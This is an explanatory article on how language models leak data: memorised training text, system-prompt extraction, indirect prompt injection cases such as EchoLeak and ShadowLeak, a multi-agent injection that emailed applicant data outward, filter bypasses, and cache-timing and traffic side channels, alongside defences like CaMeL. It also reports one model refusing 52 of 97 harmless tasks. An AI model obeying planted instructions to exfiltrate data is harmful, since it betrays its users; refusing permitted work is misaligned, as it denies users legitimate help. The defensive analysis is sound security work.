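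The Wikipedia comparison by Cooper and colleagues also divides passages by date, so the same objection partly applies. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict because they describe new events, the actual false positive rate is higher than measured. That difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap at 50 tokens, where the model reproduced training passages at nearly 20 times the rate of later ones. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how well the two groups match.

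Small fine-tuning sets are at greater risk than pretraining data because each record has more influence on the model. If a developer trains a model on 2,000 complaint letters, passing over each one several times, the model can overfit, learning the peculiarities of those letters as well as the general pattern. It will then assign them noticeably higher probabilities than similar letters it has not seen, which separates the bell curves for seen and unseen letters.

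Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about reference models in *AttackPilot*. These models give clearer signals when they are trained on less data, until they overfit so badly that they no longer resemble the target. The paper also presents an AI agent that carries out membership inference and related tests without an expert. In one test, on a small image classifier, the agent judged membership correctly 85.5 per cent of the time, against 86.7 per cent for a human expert. Runs cost 63 cents on average. Image classifiers differ greatly from language models, so the accuracy doesn't carry over, but the low cost suggests that attackers' lack of expertise offers a small company little protection.

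Testing for membership is also a poor substitute for testing for extraction. Liu and colleagues found that the records most exposed to membership inference were partly different from those most exposed to extraction. A membership test that adjusts for how predictable a text is looks for an unusual increase in its probability, whereas extraction depends on the final probability, whatever caused it. A standard legal notice can therefore be easy to extract and nearly impossible to trace to a particular training record. A strange, personal letter may show a clear increase but still be far too improbable for the model to reproduce in full.

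### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. To achieve it, training software caps the influence of each record on every adjustment to the parameters and then adds random noise. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

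P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The parameter ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. When both are 0, the record has no effect.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the customer's letter and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models that would lead an investigator to conclude that the letter was used. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, the chance of detecting a letter that was used. The probability on the right is the false positive rate, the chance of accusing a model that never saw it. Therefore:

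true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This holds for every possible test, including those not yet invented. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a negligible δ, ε = 1 limits detection to about 2.7 per cent. The test that caught 37 per cent of members in the example above could not achieve that rate on such a model. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a meaningless limit of 2,981 per cent. Applying the definition to the models that the investigator clears gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it is 99.97 per cent. Real attacks on a model trained at ε = 8 may still do badly, but the guarantee doesn't ensure it.

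A large ε can still protect an unguessable secret. Liu and colleagues cite a related bound on the chance of reconstructing a record, given p₀, the chance of guessing it without the model:

P(correct reconstruction) ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

Suppose that an attacker knows a phone number's area code and must guess seven random digits, so that p₀ is one in 10 million. Ignoring δ, the attacker's chance of success at ε = 8 is at most about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400. A single guess at the number is therefore very likely to fail, even though ε = 8 does not hide whether the record was used. For a line of poetry that an attacker could guess half the time anyway, even ε = 1 allows a chance of success of up to 73 per cent.

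Both results apply to one record at a time. If the same number appears in ten records, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record weakens to ε = 10 for the ten together. A company also has to decide whether a record means one message or everything a customer has written. The second choice protects the customer better but requires more noise for the same ε.

Liu and colleagues argue that differential privacy doesn't prevent extraction in general. Their formal proof compares two upper limits, so it doesn't show that an attack would reach either one, but a simple example supports their claim. If "The Raven" is on thousands of pages, removing one page barely changes the model. Differentially private training can therefore protect each page and still produce a model that can reproduce the poem. In their experiments on company emails, differentially private training reduced extraction from GPT-2, but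 making ε smaller reduced it further only to a limited extent, especially for passages of 10 tokens.

The noise also reduces accuracy, because the model learns less from rare examples, including legitimate ones. This loss is easiest to justify for a small fine-tuning set of sensitive records, where the risk is highest and the developer can identify exactly whose data needs protection.

### Deduplication and output filters

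Repeated passages in training data are the main known cause of memorisation, so removing them before training helps reduce it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorised text about ten times less often. These models also needed fewer training steps, so deduplication has little downside for the provider.

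Deduplication works only if the software recognises the copies. A search for exact matches may miss two editions of a novel that differ in punctuation. A phone number in an email signature may appear in hundreds of otherwise different messages. Deduplication also can't help with a model that has already been trained, or with a passage so distinctive that the model learns it from one copy. Liu and colleagues warn that careless removal of near-duplicates could make the remaining text more distinctive and so easier to extract. They inferred this from the kinds of passages that were most exposed and did not test it, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the tenfold reduction.

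An output filter compares each answer with a list of protected text and blocks the answer if too much of it matches. The provider can add a book to the list the day after a publisher complains, without retraining the model. But the memorized text stays in the weights, so anyone who steals them can extract it without the filter.

Filters can also miss near-copies. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact passage had a probability of 14.3 per cent, but the exact passage and two near-copies had a combined probability of 35.8 per cent. A filter that blocked only exact copies of the whole passage would therefore stop at most 40 per cent of these leaks. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) built a filter that blocked every exact match, but the model still leaked training text in slightly altered form. They argue that such filters give "a false sense of privacy".

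Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted Gemini 2.5 Pro in early trials by Ahmed and colleagues, but they found settings that avoided most of the interruptions and recovered three-quarters of the Harry Potter novel. A filter with looser matching would catch more near-copies, but it would also block more legitimate answers. For example, a student may ask for "The Raven", which is out of copyright, and a lawyer may need a standard contract clause word for word. A filter that only blocks matches of 50 tokens or more would let every phone number through, because phone numbers are shorter than that.

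| | Deduplication | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before training | On every answer |
| Effect on memorisation | Reduces it | None |
| Works on an existing model | No | Yes |
| Main gap | Single copies and duplicates it does not recognise | Near-copies and text missing from the list |
| Cost to honest users | Little | Blocked quotations |

A provider can use both deduplication and a filter, since deduplication leaves less for the filter to catch. It makes more sense to remove private details before training than to list them in a filter, because the list would itself be a collection of secrets. Blocking a text can also reveal that it is on the filter's list. Neither control covers documents that a developer adds to the context when the model runs. Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against memorisation won't protect a document that a search should never have retrieved.

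## Leaks from the context: system prompts, documents and prompt injection

A caller can usually extract text from a model's context more easily than from its training data, a point nccdavid made about secrets in 2024. A model retains most of its training text only loosely, if at all, but it has the exact text of the context available whenever it answers. The context may hold a developer's instructions, a company's documents and a user's private email, and the model often needs all of them to give useful answers.

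### Why a model can't keep its inputs apart

A database query can enforce the boundary between commands and data. Suppose the online shop's website lets staff search for orders by surname. The programmer writes the command in advance with an empty slot for the name, and the database interprets the command before filling the slot. Text typed into the slot therefore can't become a command. If someone types a command to delete every order, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds no match.

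A language model has no separate slot for data, because instructions and data reach it as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put labels around a document to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too. Software can check a date or an order number against a fixed format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language is too flexible for that kind of check.

### System prompts

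The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the developer put in it. A shop loses very little if a rival reads that its assistant should be polite and discuss only orders. A prompt that took months to refine may be worth copying, and one that lists the exact conditions for a refund helps a dishonest customer invent a story that meets them. Leaking a password is worst, because whoever reads it may be able to bypass the assistant and access the database.

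Many developers add a line telling the model to keep the prompt confidential. That line is text in the same sequence as the caller's input, and a caller can write text that counteracts it. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that simple text queries reliably extract system prompts, including from commercial services. As with memorised passages, a caller can also keep trying, so even a model that refused 99.9 per cent of the time would offer little protection.

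Blocking answers that contain the prompt's wording helps only a little, because a model can express the same text in another form. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw that let callers extract encoded copies of assistants' system prompts through form fields. An application can leak even if it shows callers only one of two fixed answers. Each answer can reveal up to one bit about the prompt, and a caller can combine the bits from many answers. The result may be wrong because models make things up, but repeating the questions helps expose fabrications.

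Prompts can also leak without appearing in a model's output. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which Morris and colleagues reconstructed prompts from next-token probabilities alone. Other researchers have recovered another user's prompts by timing responses. Natanzi and Tang therefore advise developers to treat a system prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover, and to keep secrets out of it.

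### Retrieved documents and connected tools

Many assistants use a company's own documents to answer questions. The software typically splits the documents into passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and adds them to the context, a process called retrieval.

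Leaked documents usually do more harm than a leaked system prompt, because they may include contracts, medical notes or personnel files. Documents can leak without an attacker, for example when a search that ignores permissions shows an employee a colleague's salary. Instructing the model not to reveal salaries to junior staff is a poor substitute for permissions, because it relies on the model to identify correctly who is asking and which facts the rule covers.

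Callers can also deliberately get a retrieval system to output its documents. Zhou and colleagues found no test of this attack on a production service among the studies they reviewed, so the evidence is weaker than for system prompts. The embeddings also need protection, because researchers have converted embeddings, including some from commercial services, back into text close to the original.

Connected tools give a model access to live data such as email, calendars and customer records. One leak can expose an entire inbox, including password-reset messages for other accounts. The instruction "Do not reveal this" works especially badly here because the user wants the assistant to share her data with her, and perhaps with colleagues she names. The model has to identify the legitimate recipients from text that an attacker may have helped to write. Planted instructions succeeded 24 per cent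 of the time against an agent running on GPT-4 in one early benchmark that Zhou and colleagues cite.

### Whose rule the input breaks

A jailbreak bypasses a rule set by the provider. For example, a customer who gets the shop's assistant to explain how to build a weapon has bypassed a policy that the provider applies to every developer.

In direct prompt injection, a user gets the model to break the developer's rules, as when a customer persuades a shop's AI assistant to grant a late refund. The assistant has broken the shop's instructions but not the model provider's policies, which don't cover the shop's refunds.

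In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document, web page or email that the application later adds to the context. These instructions conflict with what the user asked for, and usually with the developer's intent too.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. A planted web page that makes a model write something its provider forbids is both an indirect injection and a jailbreak. Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as a possible goal of prompt injection, alongside stealing data and misusing tools.

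### Three conditions for stealing data

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise her morning's email, and the assistant can also search her private files. One message, from a stranger, contains text meant for the assistant that tells it to find a contract and pass it on. The contract can leave only if three conditions hold:

1. The assistant can read private data.
2. It also reads untrusted text.
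3. It has an outgoing channel that reaches the attacker.

Simon Willison, a security researcher, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to the website breached.company. The site lists four products in which researchers disclosed such flaws between January 7th and 15th 2026: IBM Bob, Superhuman AI, Notion AI and Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

Removing any one condition stops the theft. If the assistant can't read private files or messages, it has nothing to steal. If it doesn't read the stranger's email, the stranger can't instruct it. If it has no outgoing channel, it might put part of the contract in the summary, but only the employee would see it. A developer can use these conditions to identify where a leak is possible, though the model may ignore the planted text even when all of them hold.

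Each condition is easy to miss. Private data includes anything the user said earlier in the conversation. Untrusted text can come from a well-known company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending visiting AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described the prompts as a measure against abuse and said it would stop sending them.

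Outgoing channels are the hardest to list. Sending an email is an obvious one, but an application may also contact an outside server when it displays an image or looks up a website's address. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* reports that Check Point researchers found a leak in ChatGPT through such address lookups. OpenAI patched the leak on February 20th 2026.

### Two leaks in Microsoft's Copilot

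Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider obtain confidential material from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could read the email along with her other material and send some of that material to the outsider. Anything Copilot could read for her was at risk.

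Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on June 11th. Customers didn't need to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while America's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

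Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outside links from answers and a limit on which websites the interface could load content from. The researchers bypassed all three. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft has since begun to strip certain links and images from external content, and has reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Restricting those messages keeps out much of the untrusted text, but Copilot may then miss useful information from a supplier.

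TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot's permission system didn't prevent the leak. The employee was allowed to read the files, and the stranger's email exploited her access.

The only known data thefts using EchoLeak were the researchers' own demonstrations, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known use of prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024, that exposed data from a user's inbox after she received a malicious email and clicked a link. EchoLeak is more plausibly the first such leak that needed no click.

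Varonis, a security company, found another leak in Copilot Personal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three flaws, named CoSnitch, could let an attacker silently extract data from connected apps and other information available to the user's session after one click on a malicious link. The researchers found the flaws partly because Copilot's responses revealed an undocumented feature during testing. They notified Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18th 2026. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) says the flaws also affected 365 Copilot, but its summary is AI-generated and The Hacker News mentions only Copilot Personal.

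### Keeping secrets and permission checks outside the prompt

The most dependable way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the context, because a model can't repeat text it never received. The shop's server can hold the password for the order database and use it to run lookups, so the model only has to supply the order number. The refund limit also belongs in the server's code rather than the prompt. The main drawback is the extra work for the developer.

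Retrieval, like the shop's order lookup, should run with the user's permissions, and the software should apply them before it chooses any passages, so that a colleague's salary never reaches the model. The search index also has to keep up with changes in permissions. If it updates weekly, an employee who changes departments could get answers from her old department's files for several more days.

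OWASP recommends recording which passages entered each context and whose permissions the search used. Investigators can then check whether a search crossed a permission boundary, or trace a planted instruction to the document that contained it. The log should identify passages by number and digital fingerprint, because a log of their full text could itself leak.

Permissions prevent a user from reading other people's documents, but EchoLeak shows that they don't stop an attacker from exploiting the documents the user is allowed to read. A developer can reduce that risk by giving the assistant less access than its user has. For example, an assistant summarising email from strangers rarely needs to search private files at the same time, so the developer can block file search during that task. A user who wants both would have to make a separate request, which is less convenient but removes one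 of the three conditions.

### Closing outgoing channels

If an assistant has to read both private data and untrusted text, the developer can still restrict where the assistant sends information. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a leak in Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer turning web addresses in answers into links. Users could then no longer click through to a source.

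OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to block every route for leaking data. In June 2025 researchers at Radware reported a flaw, ShadowLeak, that let a malicious email extract inbox data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses before opening them. Zvika Babo of Radware then found a way around this restriction and reported it in September. OpenAI released another fix in mid-December.

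The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in a preview feature that let chat data out despite Lockdown Mode, a setting designed to restrict ChatGPT more tightly. OpenAI has since patched the flaw.

These fixes were worth making, but a developer who blocks channels one at a time will probably miss some. It is safer to block all outgoing traffic except to a short list of destinations. That list needs care too, because a permitted service may forward data elsewhere.

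Tool calls need similar limits, such as letting the shop's assistant email only the address on the customer's account. Zhou and colleagues describe Progent, a system that enforces detailed permissions on each tool call. When fixed rules can't determine whether an action should be allowed, the application can ask the user to approve the recipient and content. However, people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them.

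### Training models to rank instructions

Providers also train models to rank instructions by source, a method known as the instruction hierarchy. They use training examples in which sources conflict and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. The related methods StruQ and SecAlign separate instructions from data with special markers that ordinary text can't contain, and train the model to ignore instructions in the data.

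Training a model to rank instructions requires little from developers and leaves the model free to use whatever it reads, but it doesn't create an enforced boundary. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues found no evaluation of the instruction hierarchy against attacks adapted to it. They report that researchers who adapted their attacks broke all eight indirect-injection defences they tested more than half the time. The survey doesn't measure how much usefulness, if any, a model loses by ranking instructions.

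In recent tests, models differed widely in their resistance to prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five models, protected only by their own training, on 949 tasks containing planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. According to the paper, GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since large-scale adaptive testing elsewhere has found successful attacks on every leading model it covered.

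A cautious model can also refuse safe work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks even when they contained no planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model recognised features of a well-known security test, in which case it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

### Planning from the trusted request alone

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents a model fooled by planted text from choosing what the system does. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

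Suppose the employee writes, "Find the delivery date in the supplier's latest email and send it to Priya." The privileged model might write a program with three steps:

1. Fetch the supplier's latest email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the delivery date.
3. Send the result to Priya.

If the email also contains an instruction to send a contract to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't send anything. The program has no step for sending a contract, and the email can't make the privileged model add one because that model never receives it. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false date.

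A false value can be more dangerous if it controls where private data goes. The employee might ask the assistant to send a contract to the address given in the supplier's email, which would let an attacker supply the address without adding a step to the task. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before sending the contract, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is allowed to read it. Someone has to write the policies for these checks, and a policy that is too strict will block legitimate messages.

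Developers can use CaMeL with an ordinary commercial API, without waiting for the provider to change its model. It protects the plan even if the model fails to recognise an attack. However, Zhou and colleagues note that it can't carry out tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the steps. For instance, an employee couldn't tell it to follow the instructions in the supplier's email, because the privileged model would have to write the program without access to those instructions.

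*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted that benchmark for systems in which a main agent delegates work to specialised agents. They tested these systems without CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL, their version for groups of agents.

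| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite probably doesn't show that it resists attacks well, because it completed only 27.8 per cent of the harmless tasks and may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's task either. With 949 trials per cell, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. The tests used no policies on where data could go, so these figures measure only how well the designs protected the plan.

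The few attacks that got past CaMeL on separate agents exploited the way agents pass work to one another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker named Julie, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. The main agent then put its summary, including the planted instruction, into a request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. It messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

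Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. An agent can pass the summary along, but the next agent's privileged model never reads it. The interpreter enforces this separation, much as a database does with its slots.

CaMeL reduced usefulness much more than the word "comparable" suggests. On a second benchmark, with 112 multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL on each agent reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and Multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85. Together, that is roughly one more failed task in seven, which a company would notice. Better models seem to lose less because they are better at writing a complete program before seeing any results.

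Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its program must cover many possibilities, such as a pop-up that may appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that such programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. Their design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

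An attacker also has more room to interfere with these agents while staying within the program. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could make an agent click through to a malicious website. The program already included a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the attacker didn't need to add one. Data policies are hard to apply here because a click at a given point on the screen may close a notice, delete a file or send a message.

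## Timing and traffic leaks between users

A service can leak information through how it responds, such as the speed of a reply or the size of an encrypted packet, even when its answers contain no secrets. This is called a side channel. Permissions and output filters don't prevent these leaks because they only examine text.

Zhou and colleagues describe an observer of timing or traffic. This could be another customer whose requests share a serving engine with those of the online shop's customer, but who can't see her traffic. It could also be someone on the network, such as her internet provider or whoever runs a café's wifi, who doesn't need an account. These observers require different defences, because separating customers' caches doesn't change packet sizes and padding packets doesn't hide a fast reply.

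### Why a fast reply gives away a cached prompt

The first token arrives sooner after a prefix-cache hit because the engine skips work it has already done. vLLM, an open-source serving engine, stores cached results in blocks of 16 tokens. It calculates each block's key from the block's own tokens and the previous block's key, so a new prompt matches the cache from the start until the first block that differs. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, found that on a model with 7 billion parameters, the first token took about 22 per cent as long to arrive with a cached prompt as with an uncached one.

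If customers share a cache, one of them can tell from a fast reply that somebody recently sent text with the same opening. Suppose a company suspects that a rival has obtained its draft contract and is asking a model about it. The company could send the draft to the same model and time the reply. A fast reply would suggest that someone else had already sent it.

Network delays make a single timing unreliable. These invented figures show ten times to the first token for prompts that should be in the cache and ten for prompts that can't be:

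| Prompts | Time to first token, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Expected hits | 180, 190, 200, 210, 220, 230, 240, 260, 310, 420 |
| Certain misses | 250, 290, 300, 320, 330, 340, 350, 370, 390, 480 |

The slowest hit took longer than nine of the ten misses, so anyone who judged by that reply alone would get the wrong answer. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the groups as a whole. It finds the moment at which the shares of replies received differ most:

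D = maxₜ (F_hit(t) − F_miss(t))

F_hit(t) and F_miss(t) are the shares of hits and misses that arrived within t milliseconds. By 240 milliseconds, seven of the ten hits and none of the misses had arrived, so D is 0.7. If caching made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would appear about 0.6 per cent of the time.

More samples make the test much more sensitive. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) took 250 timings of each kind and accepted a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, a gap of 0.3 is enough to meet that standard, while ten of each could never meet it, even if the two sets didn't overlap.

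### The 2024 audit and what providers do now

Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and early October 2024. They used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters, so nobody else would have sent it. The victim's account sent a prompt up to 25 times, then the attacker's account sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a different ending. Each test cost at most $8.44.

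The audit detected caching at eight providers. Unrelated customers shared a cache at seven of them: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this sharing affected an embedding model, while GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation. The eighth, Anthropic, also limited sharing to one organisation. Prefix reuse works only if each token's results are independent of the text after it, so the audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model processes text in one direction, which the company had not disclosed.

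The count of eight is a minimum because DeepSeek's API reported cache hits in its responses, yet the timings of hits and misses showed no detectable difference. If customers shared a cache, a count of cached tokens on the bill would also reveal a hit, without any timing measurements. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, which Gu and colleagues confirmed from the counts.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the study appeared. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, November 2026) reports that commercial APIs limit their caches to one organisation, workspace or account, and that Fireworks gives timing attacks as its reason. The paper describes general practice and doesn't repeat the audit, so it doesn't establish that all seven providers have separated their caches. Companies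 that run vLLM themselves can separate customers by adding an extra value, called a salt, to the first block's key. Each customer has a different salt, so identical text from two customers gets different keys.

Separate caches protect one account from another, but many people may use the same account. Sun and Xiao have observed resellers that send their customers' requests to the provider under a merged identity. Those customers can then share a cache, and merging them also weakens any other guarantee that relies on keeping them apart. The same applies to the shop's customers unless the shop gives the provider some way to tell them apart.

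### From detecting a cache to reading a prompt

Proving that a provider shares its cache between users is much easier than reading a stranger's prompt. An auditor can create hundreds of fresh prompts and average the results. An attacker testing for one particular text can't rely on repeated requests, because the first request puts the text in the cache, and that may be the only reason later ones are fast. When Gu and colleagues classified replies one at a time, their average precision was around 0.8 on most services, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and it fell towards 0.5 as prompts became short.

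Recovering unknown text is harder still. The attacker has to guess it token by token, and one mistake ruins every later guess because the cache requires an exact match. Gu and colleagues could not make this work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a laboratory attack called PromptPeek had a 99 per cent success rate on users' input. But the attack took 148 to 306 requests per token, or roughly 15,000 to 31,000 for a 100-token message. Gu and colleagues doubted that another such attack threatened real services, because its developers had run it without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and known what kinds of prompts to expect.

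Checking for a known text is more practical, and the latest results are strong. Sun and Xiao point out that a cache hit also speeds up other requests. An engine can process only a limited number of tokens in each step, so when it skips cached work, the requests waiting in the queue move forward. An attacker can therefore detect the hit by timing his own requests further back in the queue, even if the provider disguises the timing of the reply to the request that caused the hit.

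The test ran on a single vLLM engine with a shared cache, using recorded production traffic at up to half the engine's capacity. One attempt was enough to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. Advantage is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. An attacker who is right 99 per cent of the time in both cases has an advantage of 0.98.

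These results depend on several conditions. The attacker must share a cache with the victim, and the commercial APIs described by Sun and Xiao don't allow this between accounts. The attacker also needs the exact opening of the text, and must test it before the provider deletes the cached results, which can take from five minutes to 24 hours. No other request must arrive during the measurement, which takes at least 22 milliseconds on the hardware tested. The chance of an uninterrupted measurement falls below 80 per cent once other customers send more than about ten requests a second. An attacker can wait for a quiet period, but if the provider spreads requests over many machines, one attempt may reveal only what is cached on the machine it reaches.

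### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending text as the model writes it so that the user doesn't have to wait for the end. Encryption hides the words but preserves their length:

encrypted size = original size + constant

Suppose the shop's assistant streams "Yes, for another nine days" in six packets, each with one token and 100 bytes of other data. The tokens include the spaces before words, so the packets are 103, 101, 104, 108, 105 and 105 bytes long. An observer who subtracts 100 from each size gets the token lengths. Some services instead repeat the whole answer so far in each packet, but the observer can recover the same lengths by subtracting each size from the next.

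Length alone doesn't identify a word. "Nine", "five" and "four" all produce the same packet size, while "ten" produces a smaller one. But few sentences fit a long series of lengths and also sound like something a chatbot would write. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained two language models to find those sentences. One reconstructed the opening segment of an answer, roughly its first sentence, and the other used each reconstructed segment to help infer the next. The researchers found the weakness in 11 of the 16 services they examined, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

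The study reports reconstructing 29 per cent of responses and inferring the topic of 55 per cent. Both figures are for opening segments, which are easier to recover because chatbots often begin with stock phrases.

| Result on 10,000 GPT-4 answers | Opening segment | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic counted as correct | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Very close in meaning | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

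The standard for a correct topic was also generous. One reconstruction listed "weight loss and inflammation" as things certain foods can help with, while the real answer listed "mental focus" and "productivity". It counted as a success because a program that compares meanings gave the two sentences a similarity score of 0.53, just above the threshold of 0.5.

On traffic captured from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the topic success rate for opening segments ranged from 18 to 53 per cent. The lowest figure was for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The attack depended heavily on learning the chatbot's style. When Weiss and colleagues trained their models on general web text instead of GPT-4's answers, the rate fell to 5 per cent. An attacker can get suitable answers for training from public collections or by opening an account.

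### Recognising a topic from the whole stream

Cloudflare, which runs AI models as well as networks, responded to this work by adding text of random length to each streamed token. That makes individual token lengths harder to read, but the pattern of packet sizes and pauses in a stream may still reveal its subject. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this on 28 models. They asked each model about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, in 100 different wordings, 100 times each. They mixed these requests with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, trained classifiers to find the target topic from the encrypted traffic, and tested the classifiers on wordings they had not seen.

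Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 100 per cent. The paper reports scores above 98 per cent for 17 models, but its results table shows only 13 at 98 per cent or higher. Models from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek were among the most exposed. Scores for Google's Gemini models were 82 to 84 per cent, and the lowest score was 71 per cent, for an Amazon model.

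McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well the classifiers would work for surveillance if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations without any false alarms. Their data can't establish this, because even if none of the 11,716 background questions had triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6 in 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that found 20 per cent of the target conversations would raise about 13 false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or also describe the figures as extrapolations and recommend reading them cautiously.

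Random Quora questions are also easy to tell apart from questions about money laundering, because most have nothing to do with law or crime. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the classifiers would distinguish money laundering from a related topic such as tax evasion. However, an observer could get better results with more training data, which helped in a larger test on GPT-4o, or by combining evidence from several conversations by the same person.

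McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. All the measurements predate the fixes, so they don't describe the current risk on those four companies' services.

A network observer must therefore be able to record the traffic and have training examples from the same service, and the provider's defences must not have hidden the traffic's pattern. Whisper Leak also requires the observer to choose the topic in advance. An internet provider or a government can meet these conditions far more easily than a stranger, and their subscribers or citizens may have the most to lose.

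### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up models, creates another traffic pattern. A small model or some other shortcut guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks the guesses together. The service can send several tokens at once if the guesses are right, but sends only one if the first guess is wrong. Predictable passages therefore produce larger packets than surprising ones, even if the provider pads every token to the same length.

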